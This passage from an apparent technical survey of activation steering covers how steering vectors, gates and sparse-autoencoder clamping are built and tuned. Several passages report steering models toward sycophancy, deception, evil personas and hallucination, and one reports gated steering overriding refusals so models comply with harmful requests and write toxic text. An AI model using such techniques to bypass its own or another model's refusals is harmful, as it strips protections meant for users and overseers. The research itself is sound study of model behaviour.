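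On 50 new questions about accepting correction, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, meaning agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, the probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so this vector hardly worked on the kind of question used to build it. In free-form answers, GPT-4's ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours tested.

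### Removing the other differences

Suppose the positive texts are long film reviews and the negative ones are short restaurant reviews. The difference between their average activations then mixes sentiment with length and subject, so a model steered with it may write longer texts about films. Adding more examples of the same kind will not help, because they would differ in length and subject in the same way.

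Pairing the texts is the best protection against differences in topic. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs for each concept. A language model lists varied subjects, and a program puts each one into two versions of a fixed template that differ only in the concept, such as happy and sad, so the subject cancels out within each pair. Varying the subject also matters because a vector from 100 pairs about dogs might work only on text about dogs.

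If one averages over all tokens at once, long texts dominate. Given ten texts of 20 tokens and one of 800, the long one supplies 80% of the tokens. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids this by averaging within each prompt first and then across prompts. (It contrasts two models, one of them fine-tuned, on the same prompts.) Equal weighting does not help if the positive texts are longer as a group than the negative ones. In that case, one has to match the lengths of the two groups.

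The main risk with multiple-choice data is the answer format. If the wanted behaviour is always answer A, the vector will also contain the difference between the letters A and B. This difference cancels only if A and B are each the wanted answer about equally often. Even a balanced set may produce a vector that works better on multiple-choice answers than on prose. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which such vectors transferred only partly to open-ended text.

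Many recent studies therefore record hidden states from free-form responses. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses five instructions that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, each paired with the same 20 questions, which makes 200 examples. Using several instructions keeps the wording of any one from dominating the vector. But a model doesn't always obey its instructions. If it refuses to play an evil character, for example, the refusal would end up among the positive examples. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) first uses an LLM judge to check every response, and discards those that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

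Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples for a vegan persona. With more examples, the difference between the two averages shrank, but the vector could be applied at a higher strength before quality collapsed. Small samples exaggerate accidental differences, so a vector's length does not show how well it works. In earlier work, problems remained even with a larger set. Tan and colleagues (2024), whom Bas and Novak cite, found that spurious biases explained much of the effect on individual inputs, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

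### Why the best detector may steer badly

One can also train a linear probe on labelled hidden states to predict whether the text has the attribute. The probe's weights give the direction in which moving a hidden state raises the predicted probability fastest. A small example shows why steering with this direction can fail.

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two dimensions. Two texts with the attribute give (6, 1) and (0, 1), and two without it give (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The class means are (3, 1) and (0, 0), so the difference in means is (3, 1). The first dimension is noisy, since it varies by 6 within each class and differs by only 3 between the means. The second dimension separates the classes perfectly. Training a probe to maximize the gap between the classes gives the direction (0, 1), which puts no weight on the first dimension.

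The probe is clearly the better detector. The dot product of each hidden state with the difference in means is 19 and 1 for the positive texts and 9 and −9 for the negative ones, and no threshold separates the two groups. But the difference in means is better for steering. Adding it, (3, 1), to the negative points gives (6, 1) and (0, 1), which are the positive points. Adding the probe's direction, (0, 1), gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The probe would classify both as positive, but on average they still fall short by 3 in the first dimension. If later layers use that dimension to determine the output, the text will hardly change.

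A detector can rely on a single reliable sign of the attribute, even if that sign is a by-product that later layers don't use, whereas steering has to change whatever those layers do use, however noisy it is. However, if the gap in the first dimension came from text length, the difference in means would steer toward longer text and the probe would not. Ostermann and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that the difference in means captures a causally relevant direction, but that direction may still be the wrong one if the texts are badly matched.

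Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested both directions. They wanted LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully, and had 5,918 pairs of questions and answers with a label for true or false. Their method acts on attention heads, the units inside an attention block that each retrieve information separately. For every head, they recorded the output at the last token of each answer and trained a probe on it. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many were no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each at every generated token:

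$$x_{\text{head}} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction for that head and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along $\theta$. The method assumes that a limited number of heads carry most of the information about truth. Shifting all the heads did work less well.

The score below is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by never answering. The best steering strength depends on the direction.

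| Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The difference in means also had a drawback, because it changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe direction did. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes the model to write truthful text.

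Bas and Novak found something similar for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the difference between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well the vector steered ($r = -0.045$). Checking against the model's own output seems more useful. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) gave models sentences about people, measured how much more probability each model put on female words than on male ones, and used this score in place of a label. They used sentences with scores near zero as a neutral baseline to subtract, and weighted the others in proportion to their scores. This needs no labelled data, only a list of words for each side, but it assumes that those words reveal the concept.

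The resulting vectors followed the models' predictions more closely than the plain difference in means on six of eight models. Cyberey and colleagues then removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the vector, to reduce gender bias. Their vectors left less bias than the difference in means on six models, the same amount on one and slightly more on one. On Llama 3.1 8B, bias fell from 0.65 to 0.32 with their vector and to 0.60 with the difference in means.

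### Moving a whole distribution

Adding one vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, which can match one group to the other exactly only if both have the same spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) found in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that hidden states for toxic and harmless text have different spreads, so a fixed shift can push some values outside the range the model normally produces. Their method, Linear-AcT, draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

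The method treats each number in the hidden state separately. It sorts the $n$ values from the source texts and the $n$ values from the target texts, matches smallest with smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ by least squares. If $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, then

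$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

(The paper has $\tilde b_i^2$ in the denominator, apparently a misprint.) For source values of 0, 2 and 4 and target values of 5, 6 and 7, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 5, so the map sends the source values to 5, 6 and 7. Shifting them by the difference in means would give 4, 6 and 8, and both 4 and 8 lie outside the target range.

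The strength $\lambda$ mixes the old value with the new one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T(a)$, so 0 means no change and 1 means the full move. With an ordinary steering vector, no particular strength corresponds to "enough". Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model for each with the earlier maps in place, because each map changes the next layer's input.

Linear-AcT needs two sets of texts, typically a few hundred in all, which do not have to be paired. It assumes that each number can move independently of the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a concept is a direction across many of them. Rodríguez and colleagues report that it matched or beat earlier methods on toxicity, truthfulness and inducing concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AxBench, which scores responses from 0 to 2. Applied at one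 layer of Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.270, lower than the 0.322 for the difference in means.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All the methods so far compute a direction from hidden states without optimizing it for its effect on the text. Another approach is to search for a vector that has the desired effect. An early form finds the vector that makes a frozen model write one particular sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) does this with a small GPT-2 for positive and negative reviews, then subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one.

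The more common approach trains a single vector on many examples. Each consists of an ordinary prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that shows the attribute. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $v$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h + \alpha v),$$

so that the steered model finds the responses as likely as possible. ReFT-r1, a method from the AxBench study, works in roughly this way. It needs no negative examples, but someone has to write the responses, usually another language model. It assumes only that some direction at the chosen layer changes the output as wanted. The direction need not be one that the model itself uses for the concept, and it may pick up the style of whoever wrote the responses.

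Preference training gives each prompt a second response that lacks the attribute, and raises the probability of the first response relative to the second. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) describes one such method, RePS, and emphasises its use for suppressing a concept. For this use, RePS matched ordinary likelihood training on Gemma 2, outperformed it on the larger Gemma 3 models, and withstood jailbreaks that defeated suppression by prompting.

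Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors toward another target, the hidden states that the same response has when the prompt asks for the attribute. Their AxBench results and earlier results they cite allow a fairly clean comparison, because each method below adds one vector at layer 20 but finds it differently.

| How the vector is found | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
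| Likelihood of examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Preferences (RePS) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Matching prompted hidden states | 0.311 | 0.903 |

On the larger model, the best trained vectors score nearly three times as high as the difference-in-means vector. So the low scores of simple steering vectors on this benchmark are not evidence that steering with a single direction is too weak.

### Imitating a prompt

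Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's hidden states. They first had the model answer a question under an instruction, such as to flatter the user. They then ran the model on that same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted the hidden states token by token. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

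Their replacement keeps one direction $z$ but calculates a strength for each token from its hidden state,

$$h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,z,$$

and learns $z$, $w$ and $b$ by minimising the squared distance to the prompted hidden states. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). The numbers are an LLM judge's scores for the trait, out of 100, at the strength where the text is as coherent as with a prompt. Prompting scored 95.7.

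| | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 30.2 | – |
| Imitation, same strength at every token | 50.1 | 91.3 |
| Imitation, strength varies by token | 74.7 | 96.4 |

Varying the strength made a large difference when the method acted on one layer, but a small difference when it acted on all layers. On Llama 3.2 3B, constant vectors at every layer did slightly better than variable ones. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the appropriate tokens.

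On AxBench, the variable version at all layers scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the two Gemma models, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. On Gemma 2 9B, the best version followed 71.9% of instructions about format, compared with 85.7% for a prompt. This is partly because a single direction for "use several sections" cannot specify two sections or three.

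### Generating the change from a description

Every method above needs new data for each new concept. A hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as part of another network, can remove this need. HyperSteer, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) includes in its tests, produces a steering vector from a description of the concept and the model's hidden states. *VISTA* (2026) applies a hypernetwork to personal values, which have no ready set of contrasting texts. It infers a summary of a user's values from their answers to a few survey questions, and a small network turns the summary into a vector for Llama 3 8B. That network learns by predicting the user's answers to multiple-choice questions.

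FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues, changes the hidden states in a series of small steps instead of using one vector. A transformer block takes a description of the concept and the current hidden states as input and calculates a step for each token. It applies the step, recalculates from the new hidden states, and repeats this three times before the next layer runs. The hidden states can therefore follow a curved path, which differs from token to token. Training uses prompts, descriptions and responses that show the concept, without negative examples.

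On concepts absent from the training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.608 for HyperSteer and 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model, FLAS scored 1.113, HyperSteer 0.934 and prompting 1.091. FLAS's lead over prompting is clear on the 2B model, but its 0.022 lead on the 9B model could easily be chance. With one step instead of three, FLAS still scored 0.837 on the 2B model, so the curved path accounts for only part of its advantage. The block also needs many training concepts to handle new ones. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000, and with 1,900 it still scored below prompting.

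## Choosing the layer, the positions and the strength

Using a steering vector requires choosing the layer and tokens at which to add it, and how strongly. A vector that controls the text well at one setting may have no effect at another, or ruin the text. Most researchers generate text under many combinations of these choices, score it, and keep the combination that scores best.

### Which layer

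In a layer sweep, the researcher adds the vector at one layer at a time and measures the effect. When Panickssery and colleagues did this with multipliers of 1 and −1, the effect peaked at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an 8B Llama model. Steering at early layers barely changed the model's performance and steering at layer 15 improved it, but steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering.

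There are plausible reasons why the middle layers work best. In the early layers, the model has not yet formed a representation of the concept, so the vector has little to strengthen. An early change also passes through more layers that might undo it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests this may be why Llama 3.3 70B resisted steering more visibly at layer 33 than at layer 50, though the study chose layer 33 because the resistance showed up well there. Near the end of the network, too few layers presumably remain to turn a concept into more than a preference for certain words.

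Which middle layer works best depends on the model and the behavior being steered, so a layer number from another paper is only a starting point. For the steering method in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for sentiment was 21 on a Qwen model, 16 on a Llama model and 15 on a Mistral model. For refusal, the best layers were 20, 10 and 8, respectively.

A full search is expensive. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tried 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 runs for each behaviour on each model. The study also tested a shortcut that uses only the hidden states already recorded to build the vector. For each layer, one projects these hidden states onto the steering direction and computes

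$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. A high $d'$ means that the groups overlap little. One then steers only at the three layers with the highest $d'$, which takes 15 runs.

With vectors averaged over all tokens of the response, the best of these three layers gave a median of 100% of the full search's improvement on free-form answers, and the single layer with the highest $d'$ gave 89%. With vectors taken from the last token instead, that single layer gave only 33%, and steering was less effective overall. The shortcut also failed in some cases, such as survival instinct on Llama 3.1 8B, where the shortcut scored 0.50 and the full search scored 0.76. Each test used only 32 prompts, so the medians over 15 pairs of model and behaviour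 are more reliable than any single result.

This is compatible with Bas and Novak's finding that the gap between positive and negative examples does not predict success. They compared different behaviours at one layer and did not divide the gap by the spread, whereas $d'$ here ranks layers for the same behaviour.

### Which tokens

A program can add the vector at the tokens of the prompt, at the last token only, or at every token the model writes. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token the model wrote. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) changes only the final position, but at every layer, and justifies this partly by the difficulty of searching for a better choice. A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million possible subsets of positions.

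The choice of positions probably matters more for long texts than for short ones. A vector added only to the prompt may lose influence as the model writes more. Adding it to every new token maintains that influence, but the model then predicts each token from a shifted hidden state while also attending to the shifted activations of all the previous ones.

Both options apply the same push at every position they cover, whereas a prompt's effect varies by position. Some methods instead adjust the push at each token so that the steering direction is equally present at all of them. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that this does not resemble prompting either.

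### What counts as strong

Steering strength has no common unit. Some researchers add the raw difference in means, so a strength of 1 moves a hidden state by the full gap between the two groups' means. Others first scale the vector to length 1. Hidden states also differ greatly in size between models and generally grow with depth.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) added vectors of length 1 at every layer of nine models. The first two columns of numbers come from their paper, and the last is the second divided by the first.

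| Model family | Median length of a hidden state | Best constant strength | Strength relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6.2 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Llama | 11.4–11.9 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Aya | 43.5 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Qwen | 66–100 | 3.0 | 3–5% |
| Gemma | 203–307 | 10.0 | 3–5% |

The best strengths differ by a factor of 40, but they are nearly the same as a fraction of the hidden state's typical length. A few percent of that length is therefore a sensible first guess when steering at every layer. Steering at a single layer needs a larger addition, because the small additions at every layer accumulate. If the direction were the same at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they would add up to a vector of length 16, which is longer than a typical hidden state.

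### Why more strength stops helping

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the effect of increasing the strength in a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group than after any other. The model has no layers. Each context has its own freely trainable vector $h$, and the logits are $Wh$. The proofs assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

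The steering vector is the difference in means between contexts with the concept and contexts without it. Since the logits depend linearly on $h$, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of each token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, up to a constant that all tokens share. Here $M(z)$ is the average log probability of the token after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it the token's log-odds. The steered probability is

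$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

DExperts follows the same formula, with the difference between its two small models in place of $M$.

Suppose the text so far is "I feel", the vector is for joy, and there are three possible next tokens. "Ecstatic" has a probability of 0.1 and log-odds of 2, "happy" has a probability of 0.2 and log-odds of 1, and "tired" has a probability of 0.7 and log-odds of −1.

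| Strength | ecstatic | happy | tired | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 1.91 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word fits the concept. A token gains probability only while its log-odds are above the average of the three log-odds, weighted by the current probabilities, which is shown in the last column. More strength shifts probability toward tokens with high log-odds, which raises the average past the log-odds of one token after another. The average reaches 1, the log-odds of "happy", at a strength of about 0.88, where the probability of "happy" peaks at 36%.

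According to the first theorem, each token's probability has a single peak as steering strength increases, except that tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Off-target tokens, those outside the steered concept, peak at lower strengths than target tokens. Their peak may be at a negative strength, in which case any steering toward the concept makes them less likely.

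The total probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. In the example, the two joyful words together have a probability of 30% at strength 0, 83% at 1 and 99% at 2. Going from 2 to 3 therefore adds almost nothing to their total. It mostly replaces "happy" with "ecstatic", and the text loses variety.

We can use the same numbers to see how repetition starts. Suppose the model has just written "ecstatic", the chance of the same word again without steering is 1 in 10,000, and all other tokens have log-odds of −1. The chance of a repeat is 0.2% at strength 1 and 45% at strength 3, because $M$ is the same in every context, even when the word has just appeared.

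Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a real transformer, the logits approach fixed values as the strength $\alpha$ becomes very large, and that these values depend on the steering vector $v$ and not on the prompt. The residual stream carries the added vector $\alpha v$ to the end of the model. Later layers normalise their input, so what they write stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing, until it is far larger than everything else in the stream. The final normalisation then removes its size and leaves only its direction. When the program steers every position, the model collapses completely, giving the same next-token probabilities at each step whatever the user asked and whatever it has already written.

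At small strengths, steering raises cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. If we assume perfect training, some increase is unavoidable, because a model that already matches its data can only get worse at predicting them.

### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They built most of the vectors from 500 texts about the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

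The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared in all the models, even when only the last token was steered. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for evil included "murderous". Steering at early layers often favoured unrelated tokens. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose slowly near zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. The formula is less useful for predicting which tokens will dominate at high strength. Those that did had the most extreme log-odds at the final layer, but generally not at the middle layers where people steer.

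The curve was usually S-shaped, more clearly for joy than for lying. Some of the exceptions came from the LLM judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the concept seemed to appear early, disappear and come back. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a more precise judging prompt removed much of the early rise. The original prompt also let the judge count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the curve can stay high after the text has become useless.

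One suggested method for choosing a strength is to find the point where the text visibly degenerates, then search only below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit. *Sweep Less, Steer More* does something similar with a judge, and keeps a setting only if at least 29 of 32 responses are fluent. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster 12-step binary search over a range such as 0.1 to 1,024, and takes the largest strength that GPT-4o-mini still rates as coherent. This assumes that the attribute keeps growing until coherence fails, which is not true of many behaviours.

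### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviours, always at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few formatting behaviours instead benefited from stronger steering.

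The trait curve here rises and then falls, while the concept probability curve levels off near its maximum. Most of this difference probably comes from how the outputs were judged, since a string of joyful words counts as joy under the permissive prompt but hardly as the behaviour of a cheerful person.

The study also compared the average trait scores with those from prompting the same model.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
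|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, and steering towards public figures worked badly throughout. The rest of the ranking is less certain. In the experiment on strength, personas and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Using a single layer may also have made some behaviours harder to steer than others.

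Steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Much of the steered text was close to broken, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that judges can mistake broken text for hallucination. This casts doubt on one of the more alarming results, that steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting for hallucination.

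### Strengths that depend on the text

The peak for each token depends on the context, so no single strength can be best everywhere. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), which Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keeps an ordinary steering vector $d_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ but computes its strength from the hidden state:

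$$h \leftarrow h + (w_\ell \cdot h + b_\ell)\, d_\ell.$$

The part in brackets, called a gate, can be near zero where no steering is needed and negative where the model should be steered in the opposite direction. Training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to raise the probability that the steered model gives to a few example responses. Heyman and Vandeputte's method is similar, but it also learns the direction and does not allow negative strengths.

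Replacing a constant strength with gates for the same vectors, using ten example responses per task, raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.8% to 83.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning the gates took 195 seconds on the Llama model, compared with 3,910 seconds to search for a constant. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose from 42% to 76% for step-by-step arithmetic, on average over four models. It hardly changed for positive sentiment (86% and 87.5%) and fell from 82% to 77% for pompous vocabulary. Someone who only wants to control sentiment or style may not need a gate.

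The gates can also steer a model without a meaningful direction. CLAS reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B with a *random* vector at each layer, which is higher than the proper vector reached at a constant strength. Successful steering with a gate is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents the concept.

In October 2026, Gurgurov and colleagues tested CLAS on nine models, with nine target languages and 14 behaviours (seven pairs of opposites, such as funny and serious). Scores combined success at producing the target attribute with the answer's relevance, where relevance applied. The gates beat a constant strength on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. They averaged 84.1, compared with 74.8 for constant strength and 80.3 for prompting.

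The gates' lead over prompting comes from two attributes, though: complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text. Models mostly refuse when prompted to do either, so prompting scored 8.4 and 15.4, while the gates scored 90.5 and 61.0. Without these two attributes, prompting would average 86.8, the gates 84.8 and a constant strength 77.2. On informal style, the gates scored only 15.4, compared with 48.1 for a constant strength. This version of the gates also still requires a search for a constant strength, because training uses a penalty that pulls each gate toward the best constant already found for the model.

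### Several attributes at once

The obvious way to get a reply that is both in German and funny is to add a vector for German and a vector for humour, each at the strength that works when it is used alone. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this on all 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour and compared it with several alternatives.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths, tuned separately | 49.6 |
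| Gates, trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates, trained together | 82.5 |

Using two vectors together causes problems because each one changes the hidden states that the other's gate reads. The vectors are nearly at right angles, so they do not simply cancel. Joint training includes these changed hidden states, while training each gate alone does not. Joint training also preserved more of the models' knowledge than constant strengths did. Average accuracy on four knowledge tests, for two Llama models, was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two gates trained together and 41.6% with two constant strengths. However, joint training has to be repeated for every combination of vectors.

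K-Steering, from Oozeer and colleagues, replaces fixed vectors with gradients from a single small neural network, trained to recognise all the attributes from a hidden state. During generation, it computes the gradient that would raise the network's scores for the wanted attributes and lower those for the unwanted ones, then moves the hidden states a step in that direction. Plug and Play Language Models also followed a gradient, but had to compute it through the language model itself, whereas K-Steering computes it only through the small network. Because that network is nonlinear, the direction changes with the hidden state, and the best direction for making a text both casual and expert may not be the sum of the two separate directions.

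The step size is hard to set. When Oozeer and colleagues applied the network at all layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the best strength was 0.7 for a network trained on layer 4 and 25 for one trained on layer 27. Several small steps worked about as well as one well-chosen large step but required more computation. Several large steps quickly made the text incoherent.

On six conversational tones, K-Steering raised the probability of a single wanted tone in OLMo 2 7B by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for a difference-in-means vector. With three tones at once, the gains shrank to 0.09 and 0.04. These probabilities come from a classifier of the same design as the one used for steering, which may favour K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues used an LLM judge to check 15 cases in which the two methods differed most. It picked the same winner as the classifier in ten cases, but in only two of the five with three attributes.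 When both methods acted on all layers, neither was clearly better. In Gurgurov and colleagues' test of language and behaviour, K-Steering scored 43.2, compared with 49.6 for adding vectors at constant strength.

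## Finding and steering a sparse autoencoder feature

Researchers who build a steering vector from contrasting texts get a direction for one attribute, and they need new texts for each new attribute. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they first train the SAE on hidden states from ordinary text, without specifying any concepts, and get thousands or millions of directions at once. They then have to find which direction, if any, produces the attribute they want.

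### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE is a small two-layer network trained for one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its first layer, the encoder, turns a hidden state $x$ into activation values for a much larger number of features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the activation of feature $i$ is

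$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where training sets $w_i$ and $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

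The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of its direction because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

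The penalty has a side effect. It grows with the size of an activation, so training makes active features weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this by giving each feature a threshold. Suppose $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ lies between 3 and 5 for text about weddings and between −2 and 1 for other text. With ReLU, the feature is slightly active on some unrelated text. Lowering $b_i$ by 1 would fix that but would also reduce the wedding values to between 2 and 4. The JumpReLU function leaves values above a threshold $\theta$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero:

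$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the false alarms disappear and the wedding values stay between 3 and 5. The sparsity penalty also changes to $\lambda$ times the number of active features (the L0 penalty), regardless of how strongly each one is active.

A sudden jump has no useful slope, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold $\theta$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the values close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if it moved. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed hidden states at least as well as two other designs with the same number of active features. Several of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 with this design.

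### Clamping one feature

Clamping sets the activation of one feature $k$ to a chosen value $c$ while the model runs.

1. Run the model as far as the SAE's layer and take the hidden state $x$.
2. Compute the feature activations $f_i(x)$.
3. Decode them to get $\hat{x}$, and store the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
4. Replace $f_k(x)$ with $c$ and leave the other activations alone.
5. Decode again, add $e$, and let the model continue from the result.

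Templeton and colleagues did this at every token. Without the error, later layers would have received only the reconstruction, and the text could have changed even with no feature clamped.

The decoder is a sum, so replacing one activation changes its output by $(c - f_k(x))\,d_k$. Adding the error then gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + (c - f_k(x))\,d_k + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - f_k(x))\,d_k.$$

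The other features cancel out, so clamping is activation steering along $d_k$ with a strength that depends on the text. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, clamping requires only this feature's encoder weights and decoder direction.

For example, suppose a hidden state is (2, 3) and the SAE has no decoder bias. Feature A has direction (0, 1) and activation 1, and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. The reconstruction is (1.2, 2.6), so the error is (0.8, 0.4). Clamping B to 10 changes the reconstruction to (6, 9), and adding the error gives (6.8, 9.4). The short formula gives the same result, since (2, 3) plus 8 times (0.6, 0.8) is (6.8, 9.4). The same clamp adds 10 times (0.6, 0.8) at a token where B is inactive and subtracts 2 times (0.6, 0.8) at a token where B's activation is 12.

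This dependence on the text matters less when $c$ is far above the feature's usual activations. If a feature never exceeds 5 on ordinary text and the user clamps it to 50, the push is always between 45 and 50, which is close to adding a constant steering vector. The two methods differ more when the user wants to suppress a concept. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, whereas subtracting a constant vector shifts the activations at every token.

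While a feature is active, the steering strength equals $c - w_k \cdot x - b_k$. The gates of CLAS, which adjusts steering strength to the text, have the same form. But CLAS's weights are trained to steer, while an SAE's weights are trained to reconstruct hidden states.

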